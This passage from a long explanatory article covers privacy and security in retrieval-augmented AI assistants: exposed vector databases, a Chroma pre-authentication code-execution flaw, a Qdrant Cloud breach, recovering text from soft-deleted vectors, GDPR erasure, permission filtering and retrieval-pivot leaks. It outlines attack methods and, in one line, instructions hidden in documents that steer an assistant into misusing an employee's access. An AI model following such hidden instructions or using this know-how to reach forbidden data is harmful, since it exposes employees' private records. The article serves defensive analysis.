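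Default settings probably explain many of these cases. Qdrant's cloud service turns on authentication, encrypted connections and audit logs, but a company that runs the free version on its own server has to set them up itself. UpGuard points out that Elasticsearch, an older search database, also shipped without authentication until frequent leaks led its makers to change this.

### ChromaToast: a login check that ran too late

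Turning on authentication did not protect every Chroma server. *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* (Tonglet, 2026), a disclosure by the security firm HiddenLayer, described a flaw (CVE-2026-45829) that lets an outsider without an account take over the machine.

The flaw was that Chroma's Python server loaded an embedding model chosen by the client a few lines of code before it checked whether the client was allowed to make the request. A client creating a collection can name a model for the server to download from Hugging Face, a public site where anyone can upload one. Some models include their own code, and the server let the client's request give permission to run it. The server then rejected an attacker's request with an error, but the attacker's code had already run.

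From there the attacker can read everything the server process can read, including the stored data, passwords and keys. If the connector's logins for the HR system and the mail server are on the same machine, the attacker can use them to reach the original files.

Tonglet looked up exposed Chroma servers on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found that 73 percent ran version 1.0.0 or later, the range in which the feature exists. ThaiCERT's *Critical ChromaDB Vulnerability Could Allow Attackers to Take Over Servers* (2026) reports this as the share running vulnerable versions, which overstates the finding. Chroma also has a server written in the Rust programming language. The flaw does not affect this server, and Chroma's ready-made installation images have used it since version 1.0.0. The version number does not show which server is running, so the vulnerable share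 may be much lower.

Tonglet first reported the flaw to Chroma on 17 February 2026 and tried to make contact three more times before publishing on 18 May, when version 1.5.8 was still unpatched. Three days later, ThaiCERT noted that version 1.5.9 had been released but that there was no official confirmation that it fixed the flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45829* (2026), a security advisory updated on 29 May, still listed versions 1.0.0 and later as affected. Until a fix is confirmed, administrators can switch to the Rust server or let only trusted machines connect to the Python one.

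### The break-in at Qdrant Cloud

A company can avoid such mistakes by paying a specialist to run the database, but it then depends on how well the specialist protects its credentials. In late November 2026, intruders entered Qdrant's cloud service using stolen credentials that Qdrant used to automate internal operations. According to *Qdrant взломана. Хакеры захватили административный доступ к облаку* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report based on Qdrant's notice to customers, these credentials gave the intruders administrative rights over part of the system that manages the cloud. There they found more credentials, which gave them access to the machines that run customers' databases. Qdrant did not explain how the first credentials were stolen.

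Qdrant's security team noticed suspicious activity on 3 December, by which time the intruders had had access for at least several days. The intruders kept interfering, and that afternoon a change to database credentials disrupted the web console, the programming interface and some software downloads for 45 minutes. Qdrant then revoked the compromised access, replaced credentials, tightened network restrictions and extended its logging. It advised customers to change their keys, check their logs for unauthorised connections and look for unexpected changes in their data.

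As of 6 December, Qdrant had confirmed the administrative access but had not established that anyone took data from customers' databases. The number of affected organisations was also unknown. The lack of confirmed theft offers limited reassurance, because some of the relevant logs do not exist. The intruders' credentials let them read the directory of Qdrant Cloud users, and Qdrant did not log such reads, so it could not rule out that they had copied names and email addresses.

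The same day, Qdrant's *Security maintenance* (2026) announced urgent work on its clusters in Microsoft's Southeast Asian data centres, with about 30 minutes of downtime while Qdrant replaced the underlying machines. Just over an hour later, Qdrant announced similar work in Germany. Neither notice mentions the break-in, though the timing suggests a connection.

Qdrant promises on its cloud security page to keep customers strictly separated. Each database runs in a locked-down container with strict network rules, and the service encrypts all storage. These measures keep customers out of each other's data and make a stolen disk unreadable. They offer much less protection against someone who administers the machine running the database, because the database has to work with decrypted data. Premium customers can supply their own storage keys, but a running database needs those keys too. A company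 that keeps its chunk text on its own servers and uploads only vectors exposes less, although an intruder could still try to invert the vectors.

### One deleted file and its copies

Suppose the driver leaves the company and HR deletes the personnel file because the company no longer has any reason to keep it. This removes only the original. The assistant can keep answering from the copy until the connector detects the deletion, and a connector that checks only for new and changed files will never detect it.

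Once the connector detects the deletion, the database has to find the file's twenty or so chunks, which is easy if each one carries the file's identifier. A search for that identifier will miss an email in which a manager discusses the dismissal, because the email is a separate document with its own identifier. Unless the company has recorded which chunks concern which person, someone has to search for the driver's name and read the results.

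The cache of earlier answers may still hold an answer that gives the driver's notice period. If the system recorded which chunks each answer came from, it can delete that answer alone. Otherwise, it must clear the whole cache.

Logs are harder, because a company has good reasons to keep them. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should monitor the raw text of prompts and retrieved passages so that investigators can detect attacks and trace them afterwards. If a company stores all this text, each question that retrieves the driver's file adds another copy of the passage to the log, where engineers and monitoring firms can read it. The researchers also recommend recording document identifiers and hashes, which are short codes calculated from a text that change if the text changes. A company could scan passages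 for hidden instructions as they pass through and store only the identifiers and hashes, which would still show which document an answer came from. But investigators would lose the exact wording, which they may need if someone has since altered or deleted the document.

Some copies are on other companies' machines. Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*, reported in November that attackers had accessed chat transcripts at Fireworks AI, a company that hosts language models. The transcripts came from fewer than 1 percent of the workspaces on Notion, a service for notes and company documents, and most of them could not be attributed. A transcript can expose any private text the assistant quoted, even if nobody has accessed the index. A host that cannot tell whose transcript it holds also cannot find the right one when somebody asks for deletion.

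Backups keep everything as it was on the day the company made them. Deleting one file from a compressed backup is usually impractical, so companies tend to let old backups expire. Until then, restoring one after a crash brings the driver's file back, unless the company keeps a list of deletions and repeats them afterward.

### What soft deletion leaves in the index

Vectors are hard to delete from an HNSW index because a search follows links from one vector to the next. Removing a vector without repairing the graph cuts every path through it and can leave some of its neighbours hard to reach. Finding new links for those neighbours takes time, so many databases use soft deletion. They mark the item as deleted and exclude it from results, but leave its vector in the graph.

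Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, tested how much an attacker could get from these remnants. Their attacker can read the database's files but cannot use its search interface or see the original text. An insider, a badly configured storage account, a stolen backup or a flaw like ChromaToast could provide such access. The researchers stored 5,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 512 characters in each of three systems and deleted 500 of them.

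In Chroma, the normal interface correctly returned nothing for the deleted items, but the files had not shrunk, and a function of the underlying index library returned all 500 vectors, practically identical to the originals. In FAISS, a search library developed at Meta, the index type the researchers used has no delete function, so an application can only hide an item. The evidence is weaker for the third system, Weaviate. Its files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion, which is consistent with the vectors still being there, but the researchers could not extract them. They also note that some databases remove deleted vectors later in a batch, which growth right after deletion does not rule out.

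The researchers then ran the recovered vectors through Vec2Text, the inverter that Morris and colleagues built. They scored the results with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

| What the attacker feeds to the inverter | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Deleted vectors from Chroma | 0.207 |
| Vectors stored at 8 bits per number | 0.193 |
| Vectors compressed by product quantization, which replaces groups of numbers with entries from a codebook | 0.162 |
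| Vectors stored at 1 bit per number | 0.123 |
| Vectors with so much added noise that nothing of the original direction remains | 0.073 |
| Vectors after a secret rotation | 0.073 |
| The same vectors with the rotation undone | 0.215 |
| Encrypted vectors whose key no longer exists | 0.000 |

The noise row provides the baseline for the others. Vec2Text writes fluent English from any input, and any two pieces of encyclopaedia text share some common words, so a score of about 0.07 means the attacker has learned nothing. The leak from Chroma is the difference between 0.207 and that baseline. In a separate test on 98 biographies of living people, the inverter still recovered 25.5 percent of personal names and 46.4 percent of places. To check that these did not come from similar records remaining in the database, the researchers picked 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere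 else. They recovered at least one name or place from 9 of them.

An attacker could probably do better, because the passages were several times longer than the 32-token texts used to train the inverter. This mismatch may also be why extra rounds of correction hardly helped. One round scored 0.204, and ten or more reached about 0.207. One round takes 31 milliseconds per vector, so a single graphics processor could process a million deleted vectors in under nine hours.

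The rotation rows show a defense that preserves distances, like the encryption described in the previous section. Rotating every vector by a secret matrix reduced the attack's success to the floor, and the company could still search the rotated vectors. But the server needs the matrix for each new question, and an attacker who finds it in a configuration file next to the index can reverse the rotation.

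*Ghost Vectors* goes too far in claiming that the attacker does not need to know the company's encoder. Three other encoders also placed the reconstructed texts close to the originals, which confirms that the texts were similar in meaning but does not show that the inverter can read another encoder's vectors. The inverter scored 0.020 on vectors from OpenAI's encoder.

On 1,000 invented patient records, the inverter recovered 49.9 percent of surnames and 28 percent of diagnoses but no birth dates or record numbers, even though ROUGE-L was only 0.085, barely above the floor. When the researchers fed it 200 random vectors, it produced many names, but none belonged to a patient, so pure luck is unlikely. A stricter control would have used a different patient's vector, to measure how often the inverter gets a common surname right by writing a typical record.

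*Ghost Vectors* also reports the clinical-notes test mentioned in the previous section, in which an off-the-shelf inverter scored 0.009 on 100 real intensive care notes. The paper's later experiments partly support the view of Liu and colleagues that the attacker was weak. Further training on medical transcripts and some of the hospital notes raised the score to 0.077, and a more thorough search for the best wording raised it to 0.232 on notes the researchers had held back. However, clinical notes are full of stock phrases, and the researchers did not measure the retrained inverter's score on random vectors, so some of the 0.232 may be medical boilerplate. The low first score is still no reason to leave deleted notes in an index, since attackers can keep a copy and wait for a better inverter.

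The researchers also identified people from the vectors of deleted portraits, naming the right person out of 158 in 99 percent of cases. They compared each deleted vector with those of other photographs of the same people that were still in the database. If a company deletes every photograph of someone, an attacker needs a picture from elsewhere for the comparison.

Deleted vectors also continue to affect searches. In a small FAISS index of 1,000 passages with 50 marked as deleted, searches took exactly as long as before because they still passed through the deleted items. Permanently removing those items made searches 4.3 percent faster. *Ghost Vectors* suggests that an outsider could time queries to find out whether items had really been removed, but the difference was 1.5 millionths of a second, which would be very hard to detect over a network.

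### Destroying the key instead of the data

Chakraborttii and colleagues propose making the leftover vectors unreadable without removing them from the graph. Each user has an encryption key. When the company has to delete a user's data, the system encrypts that user's vectors in place, destroys the key and creates a new one for data stored later. For 500 vectors this took 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 2.25 seconds for rebuilding the index. ROUGE-L, a measure of text overlap, fell from 0.207 to 0.000.

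The score of zero makes the method look better than it should, since even vectors that carry no information score 0.073. Encryption turns a vector into random bits, and about one in 256 random 32-bit patterns does not represent an ordinary number. With 768 numbers per vector, about 95 percent of encrypted vectors would contain at least one such pattern, so the inverter was probably failing on invalid input. The case for the method rests on its cipher, AES-256, which nobody is known to have broken, and that argument also holds against better inverters.

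Deleting an encryption key protects the data only if the key is really gone. Chakraborttii and colleagues warn that SQLite, a small database that Chroma uses for its records, marks the space of deleted rows for reuse without wiping it. A key can therefore stay on the disk for some time after an ordinary deletion, so they recommend keeping keys in separate hardware. The same would apply to any chunk text in an SQLite file, which an attacker can read directly, without an inverter to reconstruct it from embeddings.

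Old copies are the larger gap. An ordinary index searches readable vectors, and key rotation encrypts them only when someone asks for deletion, so earlier backups still contain them in readable form. The researchers attacked vectors from such a backup and again scored 0.207. Their comparison of defences obscures this problem because it tests the two methods against different attackers. Rebuilding the index looks ineffective, with a score of 0.207, because they assume that the attacker copied the files beforehand, while key rotation scores 0.000 against an attacker who arrives afterwards. An earlier copy defeats both methods, as the researchers acknowledge in their discussion of limitations. Key rotation is therefore faster than a rebuild but no more thorough. It also makes searches less accurate. With the encrypted vectors still in the graph, they found 90.4 percent of the correct top ten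 results.

If the company encrypted each user's vectors in the backups with a separate key from the start and kept the keys elsewhere, it could make one user's vectors unreadable in every backup by destroying that user's key. The live index would still need readable vectors for ordinary searches, so the company would have to overwrite or encrypt those separately.

The method also produces a signed certificate of each deletion. The signature covers the user's identifier, the old and new key numbers and the time. The certificate gives an auditor evidence that the company's system recorded a key change, but not that the key had no copies or that the log and the cache hold none of the deleted data.

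### What data protection law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. The driver's file and its chunks clearly meet that definition. The vectors hardly need separate analysis when the company holds them, because each one is linked to a chunk or a document about the driver. The German authorities' guidance on RAG fits this view, since it treats the vector database as holding data about people.

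The case is harder when a host receives only vectors and reference numbers. Whether that data is anonymous depends on whether anyone could identify the driver by means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost and available technology. The inversion experiments make it difficult to argue that vectors are anonymous, because recovering names can take milliseconds per vector on ordinary hardware, at least for short texts and a known encoder. The argument for anonymity is stronger for long chunks and a private encoder, but better inverters could weaken it while the host still holds the same vectors. Titles and author names in the metadata can identify people without any inversion.

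Under the GDPR, a company must erase a person's personal data without undue delay if the person asks and one of the listed grounds applies, such as the company no longer needing the data. The GDPR also forbids keeping data in identifiable form for longer than necessary and requires companies to be able to demonstrate that they comply. A search that returns no results is poor evidence of erasure, because the vector can remain in the file.

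Whether soft deletion breaks the law is less clear than *Ghost Vectors* implies. The GDPR does not define erasure. The paper cites the European Data Protection Board's Guidelines 5/2019 for the rule that erasure must be verifiable and irreversible and must extend to backups. Those guidelines are about removing results from search engines, so they are weak support for a rule about database files. A company could argue that a vector marked as deleted and due for cleanup within days is in the process of being erased. That argument is much harder to make if the index type has no delete function and the company never rebuilds the index.

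## Permission checks at retrieval

Similarity search does not check permissions, so an HR manager and a warehouse temp who type the same words get the same chunks. Without a separate permission check, an employee in purchasing could learn of a driver's dismissal by asking the assistant. Locking the database, choosing a careful host and deleting everything the law requires do not prevent this, because employees can still query whatever remains in the store.

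In tests on a store shared by several tenants, *Securing the Agent* (2026) found that 98 to 100 percent of searches run without a permission check returned another tenant's data. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), which tests the stored memories of AI assistants, found forbidden items in 82 percent of 100,000 prompts assembled without one. These rates depend on how much forbidden material closely matches the test questions, so they do not predict the rate in an ordinary office.

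### Twelve chunks and two places for the filter

Suppose the corpus has only twelve chunks, the system returns three, and the employee in purchasing asks again how much notice the company must give the haulage firm. The similarities in this table are invented.

| Rank | Chunk | Similarity | Who may read the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Haulage contract, termination clause | 0.91 | Purchasing, Legal |
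| 2 | Legal department's email about the haulage contract | 0.88 | Legal |
| 3 | Driver's personnel file, notice period | 0.86 | HR |
| 4 | Memo on planned dismissals at the depot | 0.83 | HR |
| 5 | Haulage contract, renewal clause | 0.80 | Purchasing, Legal |
| 6 | Board minutes on replacing the haulage firm | 0.77 | Board |
| 7 | Cleaning contract, termination clause | 0.72 | Purchasing, Legal |
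| 8 | Staff handbook, notice periods | 0.70 | Everyone |
| 9 | Haulage price list | 0.58 | Purchasing |
| 10 | Drivers' salary table | 0.41 | HR |
| 11 | Parking rules | 0.20 | Everyone |
| 12 | Canteen menu | 0.04 | Everyone |

With post-filtering, the system searches first and applies permissions to the results. The search returns chunks 1, 2 and 3, and the filter removes 2 and 3, so the prompt contains only chunk 1, the termination clause. With pre-filtering, the system first rules out the five chunks that purchasing may not read, then ranks the other seven. The prompt contains chunks 1, 5 and 7.

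If the filter works, the driver's passage stays out of the prompt either way. But under post-filtering, the database has already sent the passage to the application, which may log it before discarding it. Darapaneni and colleagues call post-filtering the easiest pattern to build and the weakest, because if the filter fails, nothing else keeps the passage from reaching the model.

According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Namboothiri found that post-filtering, which retrieves first and checks permissions afterwards, exposes unauthorised context in 86.1 percent of "base queries". The survey does not describe the corpus or define exposure for this much-cited figure. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, post-filtering let no forbidden item into any prompt, as a working filter should. The 86.1 percent therefore probably counts forbidden chunks that reached the application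 before the filter removed them. If so, it measures how often forbidden chunks closely matched the test questions and is little evidence of what users or the model saw. Namboothiri argues for authorization-first retrieval, in which permissions determine which chunks the search may consider.

Post-filtering also leaves gaps in the results. The usual remedy is to fetch more chunks than the prompt needs. If the system fetches $\alpha k$ chunks and a share $h$ of them is forbidden, $\alpha k(1-h)$ remain, which is fewer than $k$ exactly when

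$$h>1-\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

*Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) gives this condition for a system that hides suspected fakes, and it applies equally to permissions. In the example, fetching twice as many chunks returns the first six. Four of them are forbidden, so $h$ is 0.67, above the limit of 0.5, and only two chunks remain. Fetching nine leaves five. Doubling falls short even though only 42 percent of the chunks in the whole corpus are forbidden, because forbidden chunks cluster by subject and a question about notice periods matches many chunks from HR's files.

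When few items are forbidden, post-filtering finds the same share of the right items as checking permissions before ranking. This was the case in the memory test, with eight forbidden items among the candidates and 20 items fetched. Compared with no check, checking before ranking raised that share by 0.298 in the top five, presumably because forbidden items no longer took up places.

Pre-filtering is harder to combine with an HNSW index because removing forbidden vectors from the graph would cut the paths that lead to permitted ones. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) describes a search that may pass through forbidden vectors but checks authorisation before adding any vector to the results. No forbidden text leaves the database, and the search still returns a full set of results, but forbidden vectors still affect the search's route and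 duration.

### What missing results give away

If an assistant normally cites three sources but cites only one for a particular question, the employee can infer that two closer chunks exist and are off limits. The employee can then learn more by varying the question. If a query about one driver's notice period returns no sources, and the same query about every other driver returns three from the staff handbook, HR probably has restricted documents about the first driver. A notice that two results are hidden makes the leak worse. Refilling the list with permitted chunks removes this signal.

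Clarifying questions can leak private information in the same way. When a user types a surname, the assistant may ask whether they mean the accountant or the driver under notice of dismissal. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), which covers assistants that query company databases, therefore recommends applying the policy before the system shows the user any possible matches.

Even a full list of permitted results can depend on hidden documents. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) studies this problem in PostgreSQL, Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, widely used database and search systems that keep all users' data in shared indexes. It cites earlier work in which a database query's running time revealed whether a hidden row contained a value the attacker had chosen. Keyword search also leaks information through ranking formulas, which give more weight to rare words.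 A common weight is $\ln(N/n)$, where $N$ is the number of documents and $n$ is the number that contain the word. If an employee searches 10,000 documents for a driver's surname that appears only in the employee's own note, the surname has a weight of 9.2. If nine hidden documents also contain it, and the system counts them, the weight is 6.9. An employee who can see scores could detect the difference without opening any of the hidden documents.

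Pure vector search has no such word counts. But *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes combinations of vector and keyword search as the mainstream, so many assistants may have this leak. An employee needs patience and a way to see scores or compare rankings to exploit it, so it is a smaller worry than a filter that somebody forgot to switch on.

### Copying permissions and keeping them current

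Every filter needs a record of who may read each chunk. The original systems hold that information, so the connector program has to copy it along with the text. The personnel file may have no reader list of its own and inherit its permissions from the HR folder. The connector then has to look up the folder's permissions, apply any exceptions for that file, and attach the result to all twenty or so chunks.

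When an employee changes jobs, access is easier to update if the chunks carry the names of groups rather than people. If they carry "HR", and the system looks up each employee's groups at the time of the question, an employee who moves from HR to purchasing loses access as soon as the staff directory changes. If they carry individual names, the connector has to edit every chunk the employee could read. Group names do not help when the rule for a document changes, and Darapaneni and colleagues consider filters on copied permissions brittle because one such change touches every chunk.

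If the assistant stores a summary of the legal department's email and the driver's file, only people who may read both originals should be able to read the summary, and in this example there may be no such people.

A company can also keep permissions out of the index and check them through a central service. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, the documentation of an open-source permission system, describes two ways to do this. The application can check each retrieved chunk separately, which takes many small requests, or it can request one list of everything the employee may read and keep only the chunks on it. The list can be very long for someone with wide access, but the application could pass it to the search as a pre-filter.

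Copied permissions go out of date between synchronisations. If the connector runs every hour and HR withdraws someone's access five minutes after a run, the assistant may keep answering from the file for 55 minutes after the HR system has blocked them. If the connector fails silently, the delay lasts until somebody notices. A delay in granting access is only a nuisance, because a newly authorised employee gets too few results.

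*Bounded Provisional Visibility* describes the trade-off between checking permissions after the search and filtering inside the index. A check after the search can consult the authoritative record, so it reacts quickly to changes. A filter inside the index returns a full list of results, but it depends on how soon the database makes a change visible to searches. Darapaneni and colleagues use both, combining a filter on copied permissions with a second check after retrieval, and they keep the most restricted class in a separate part of the store. The second check can catch a recent change only if it consults the original system, because rechecking the same stale copy would give the same answer.

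Some chunks arrive without permissions, perhaps because the connector could not read the list, so the company has to decide whether to show or hide them by default. Liu and colleagues tested showing them, using a set of 192 documents. With complete labels, filtering before retrieval blocked the unauthorised documents. When 12.5 percent of the labels were missing and the system treated unlabelled documents as open, word-for-word copying returned at a rate of 9.4 to 12.5 percent. That rate is close to the share of missing labels, which suggests that almost every unlabelled document was open to copying. Hiding unlabelled documents from everyone would prevent these leaks, but would lead to complaints from users who should have access.

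*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) discusses newer schemes that build the policy into the vectors themselves. One, Trans-RAG, transforms the vectors differently for each policy, so that a question matches only documents under the same policy. The search then needs no labels, but if a document moves to another policy, the company has to transform its vectors again.

### Letting the database enforce the rule

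If developers write the permission filter into the application, they have to remember it in every function that searches. Row-level security moves the rule into the database. An administrator attaches a rule to a table, for example that only members of the groups named in a row can see it. The database engine then applies the rule to every query, so a search returns only permitted rows even if the developer forgot the filter.

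*Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) compared two designs on 50,000 documents belonging to 20 tenants. One searched a table of vectors, looked up the metadata in a second table and combined the two in application code. The other did all of this in a single database query. Over 1,000 queries, the first design leaked another tenant's documents 0.2 percent of the time and the second never did.

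The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Both designs ran on PostgreSQL, and the leaks came from simulated programming errors in the application's filter, so the 0.2 percent leak rate reflects how often the simulation introduced errors, not how often real developers make them. That rate is also based on only two leaking queries, and a run of 1,000 queries without a leak is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 percent.

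The single query also lacked row-level security in the strict sense. Budigi and Sirigiri print a query that names the tenant and the permitted users in its own conditions. Unless a rule attached to the table applies the filter, a developer can leave out a condition as easily as a line of application code, although Budigi and Sirigiri write that nobody can forget such a filter.

The argument for row-level security still holds despite these objections because it rests on how the mechanism works, but row-level security has its own weaknesses. An assistant usually connects to the database under one account for all employees, so the application must tell the database which employee is asking. If it passes on the wrong name, the database applies another person's permissions. PostgreSQL also exempts a table's owner from these rules by default, so they don't restrict an assistant that connects as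 the owner unless an administrator changes the setting.

Permission checks need not make retrieval slow. When Budigi and Sirigiri restricted the search by tenant and category, the typical query took 0.46 milliseconds in the single-query design and 1.77 milliseconds in the split design. With a date restriction, the times were 0.75 and 9.63 milliseconds. They do not recommend a single PostgreSQL server for the largest companies, and would keep those companies' older documents in a specialised vector database.

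They also found that the two tables in the assistant's store disagreed for an average of 3.54 milliseconds after an update, and that using a single table reduced this to zero. Combining the tables does not shorten the delay between the HR system and the store, which is usually far longer.

### Filters that infer permissions from language

All these checks need labels, and many companies have never labelled their files properly. Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (*ARBITER*, 2025) tested whether a language model could use a plain description of someone's role to decide what they may access. Their system first asks a model whether the role permits the question. The system then adds the role to the search query, generates an answer, checks the answer against the retrieved text, and asks the model whether the role permits the answer.

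For documents they used 603 spells from the game Dungeons & Dragons, each labelled with the character classes that may cast it. A wizard may ask about Fireball but not about Cure Wounds. Of 389 test questions, the system should have blocked 261 and answered 128. The comparison was a static filter that matched the user's role exactly against the label. Lorenzo and colleagues summarise the results as F1 scores, which combine precision $P$, the share of blocked questions that deserved it, with recall $R$, the share of forbidden questions that the filter blocked:

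$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Across four small open models, the learned filter scored 0.83 to 0.89 and the static filter 0.93 to 0.94. The learned filter's best score, 0.89, is close to the static filter's 0.93, but the two filters differ more in precision and recall.

| With Qwen2.5-14B, the best model | Learned filter | Static filter |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden questions answered, out of 261 | about 23 | about 5 |
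| Permitted questions blocked, out of 128 | about 35 | about 32 |

The learned filter let through more than four times as many forbidden questions as the static filter. The static filter's few failures are weak evidence about exact matching. Lorenzo and colleagues attribute them to two causes: the search sometimes missed a relevant spell, and the model sometimes answered from what it already knew about a famous game. A model has no such knowledge of a private personnel file, so the static filter should do better on private documents with correct labels than it did here, but the learned filter's failures can't be explained in a similar way.

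Newer models would probably judge roles more accurately than these, the largest of which had about 14 billion parameters. But the questions were ordinary requests, and nobody tried to manipulate the filter into a wrong decision. A question's wording can affect a filter's accuracy even without bad intent. Liu and colleagues report that the recall of another filter, for company secrets, dropped to 74.35 percent when people left out the name of the project.

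The blog post *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues that a language model should never make the access decision, though it may help people write and review the rules. The ARBITER results support that division of work. When a model proposes labels for the files in advance, a person can correct its errors before anyone asks a question, but an error made at the time of the question leaks the text immediately. Where there are no labels, a learned filter is still much better than nothing. Without a filter, the F1 scores in the same test were between 0.32 and 0.43.

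### From a permitted chunk to a forbidden one

A system can check permissions correctly during the search but fail to check them in the next step. Some assistants add a knowledge graph, which links each chunk to the people, firms and systems it mentions. After the vector search, the assistant follows these links to collect related text. In the example, the employee's question retrieves the termination clause, which purchasing may read. The clause names the haulage firm, which the graph links to the board minutes about replacing the firm. Unless the system checks permissions again, the minutes enter the prompt.

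Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, measured this leak, the retrieval pivot, on three collections: an artificial set of 1,000 documents from four tenants, 50,000 Enron emails with departments as tenants, and 887 sections of American companies' annual reports with industries as tenants. Vector search with a permission filter leaked nothing in any of them.

| Collection | Questions that brought forbidden items into the context | Forbidden items per question |
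|---|---|---|
| Artificial company documents | 95.4% | 16.0 |
| Enron emails | 69.5% | 7.1 |
| Annual reports | 8.5% | 0.4 |

The first row covers 350 ordinary questions, with no planted documents or attempts to trick the system. Shared employees were the most common known link between tenants, but 52 percent of the leaking questions involved none of the links that Thornton had built in. In those cases, dates, sums of money and generic terms connected otherwise unrelated documents. A better embedding model raised the rate from 95.4 to 99.4 percent because it found more relevant chunks, which mentioned more names.

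The rates range from 8.5 to 95.4 percent, so a company cannot guess its own from them. The Enron result is the most useful of the three because the emails are real, although Thornton assigned their confidentiality levels by keyword. The counts refer to the text given to the model. When Thornton had three commercial models write answers from that text, names from the forbidden items also appeared in the answers, at a rate of at most 0.32.

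Every leak happened exactly two links from a retrieved chunk. Thornton presents this as a structural property of such graphs, and the test settings also made it hard to observe leaks at any other distance. A path between two chunks through a shared name is two links long, and the standard setup followed links no farther than that.

The fix is to check the tenant and confidentiality level of every item the graph returns. This cut leakage to zero in all three collections and added less than a millisecond. The result is almost true by definition, because a leak in this test is an item with the wrong label, which is what the check removes. The check also removes some context. It discards names shared between tenants, because they have no tenant label, and the artificial collection's prompts shrank from 110 items to 56. Thornton suggests that a better version would record which tenants mention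 each name, let the search pass through the name, and check the chunks it leads to.

The survey by Liu and colleagues cites Thornton for the claim that such defences remain vulnerable when 5 to 10 percent of labels are corrupted. But Thornton reports no leakage when 5 percent of the confidentiality labels were changed at random, or when up to 10 percent were forged.

But those tests hardly cover the main danger, which is that a confidential document gets a label that lets too many people read it. If the connector labels a board paper "everyone", for example, any filter will let it through. The random errors changed confidentiality levels but left the tenant labels intact, and the tenant labels provided most of the protection. The forgeries put another tenant's name on documents the attacker had planted, which does not make the other tenant's own documents readable. Thornton, too, warns that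 targeted forgery could defeat the check, and advises that only the system should assign labels, never the person who uploads a document.

### Permissions that are valid but too wide

Suppose somebody in HR saved the memo on planned dismissals in a folder open to the whole company because a colleague needed it quickly. The connector copies the folder's permission, every filter works, and the assistant shows the memo to an employee in purchasing. No check at retrieval can detect this kind of oversharing, because the employee does have permission to read the memo.

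Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, is the best-known case. John (2026) reports in the *Fortune* article *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that, according to Microsoft, Copilot brings up only company data that the user already has permission to view. Microsoft also calls oversharing one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot, and publishes a plan for fixing it. The usual causes are sites shared with the whole company, public links, and groups whose membership nobody has reviewed for years.

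Microsoft is right that Copilot grants nobody new access rights. An employee who finds the memo through Copilot could have opened it the day before. The objection is that Copilot reduces the effort of finding it. Michael Bargury, a founder of the security firm Zenity, told John that companies had relied on friction to put off curious employees, and that AI agents do not get tired or frustrated. An employee looking for the memo by hand has to suspect that it exists and guess where it is. An employee who asks an assistant for help planning next quarter's deliveries may get the memo without having looked for it.

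The argument about friction is convincing, but nobody has shown how often such leaks occur. Bargury says that Zenity has seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had it, but he gives no count, and Zenity sells products that monitor AI agents. The viral video in John's headline, in which Copilot tells an employee about her own dismissal, is a comedy sketch. Vendors' survey figures on oversharing warrant the same caution, because these firms often sell products to prevent it.

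Companies can narrow the permissions in the original systems. This fixes the problem for both people and assistants, but it takes a long time in a firm with years of forgotten folders. Meanwhile, they can leave the riskiest sites out of the corpus or put them in a separate index. Wide permissions also help outside attackers, because instructions hidden in a document can make an assistant use whatever access the employee has.

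In addition to permissions, many companies label certain documents confidential and set a data loss prevention policy that forbids particular programs to process anything with that label. In February 2026, Microsoft acknowledged that an error in its code had let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential despite such policies, and said it had addressed the issue.

John reports that the error affected emails in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders. Users could already read these emails, so the permission check had not failed, and the error did not by itself show anyone a colleague's mail. However, the assistant processed text that companies had explicitly excluded, and copies may have remained in prompts and logs. If the same error had affected shared folders, a company that relied on the label to make up for loose permissions would have been worse off.

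### Conclusions from permitted documents

Even with correct labels and narrow permissions, an employee can infer private information by combining several harmless documents. Suppose that, under the staff handbook, drivers with ten years' service get three months' notice. The delivery rota, open to everyone, omits one driver's name from the first of June. A purchase order that the employee may read, dated the first of March, shows that the company hired an agency to find a replacement. None of the three mentions a dismissal, but together they make it likely that this driver was dismissed.

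The filter checks permissions for each chunk separately, so it can approve three chunks that together reveal a secret the user isn't allowed to know. Writing rules for such combinations in advance is impractical, because a corpus of 10,000 documents contains about 50 million pairs and 167 billion sets of three. Namboothiri lists this problem as "cross-domain synthesis leakage" among the ways that authorisation can fail in RAG, but the evidence is limited, and how often assistants reveal secrets this way is an open question.

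People could always make such deductions, but an assistant makes them easier, much as it makes overshared files easier to find. One question about staffing at the depot may bring all three documents into the same prompt, and the generator may include the conclusion in its answer even if the user didn't ask for it. A check on the finished answer could catch some cases if HR gave it a list of sensitive subjects such as dismissals. But the check would have to recognise conclusions in free text, with the error rates of a learned filter, and the list would itself be confidential. Once somebody has noticed a revealing combination, the company can restrict one of the documents, though restricting the rota would also take it away from the people who plan deliveries.

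## Separate indexes and isolation between tenants

A missing label can expose the driver's file only because HR's chunks share an index with everyone else's. If HR had its own index and purchasing's assistant had no key to it, a filter mistake could not bring the file into purchasing's answers. Separation matters even more when several companies use the same supplier. Suppose the company and the haulage firm rent their assistants from the same supplier. They are then tenants on the same infrastructure, and the haulage firm has a strong interest in seeing the company's board minutes about replacing it.

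### From labels to separate machines

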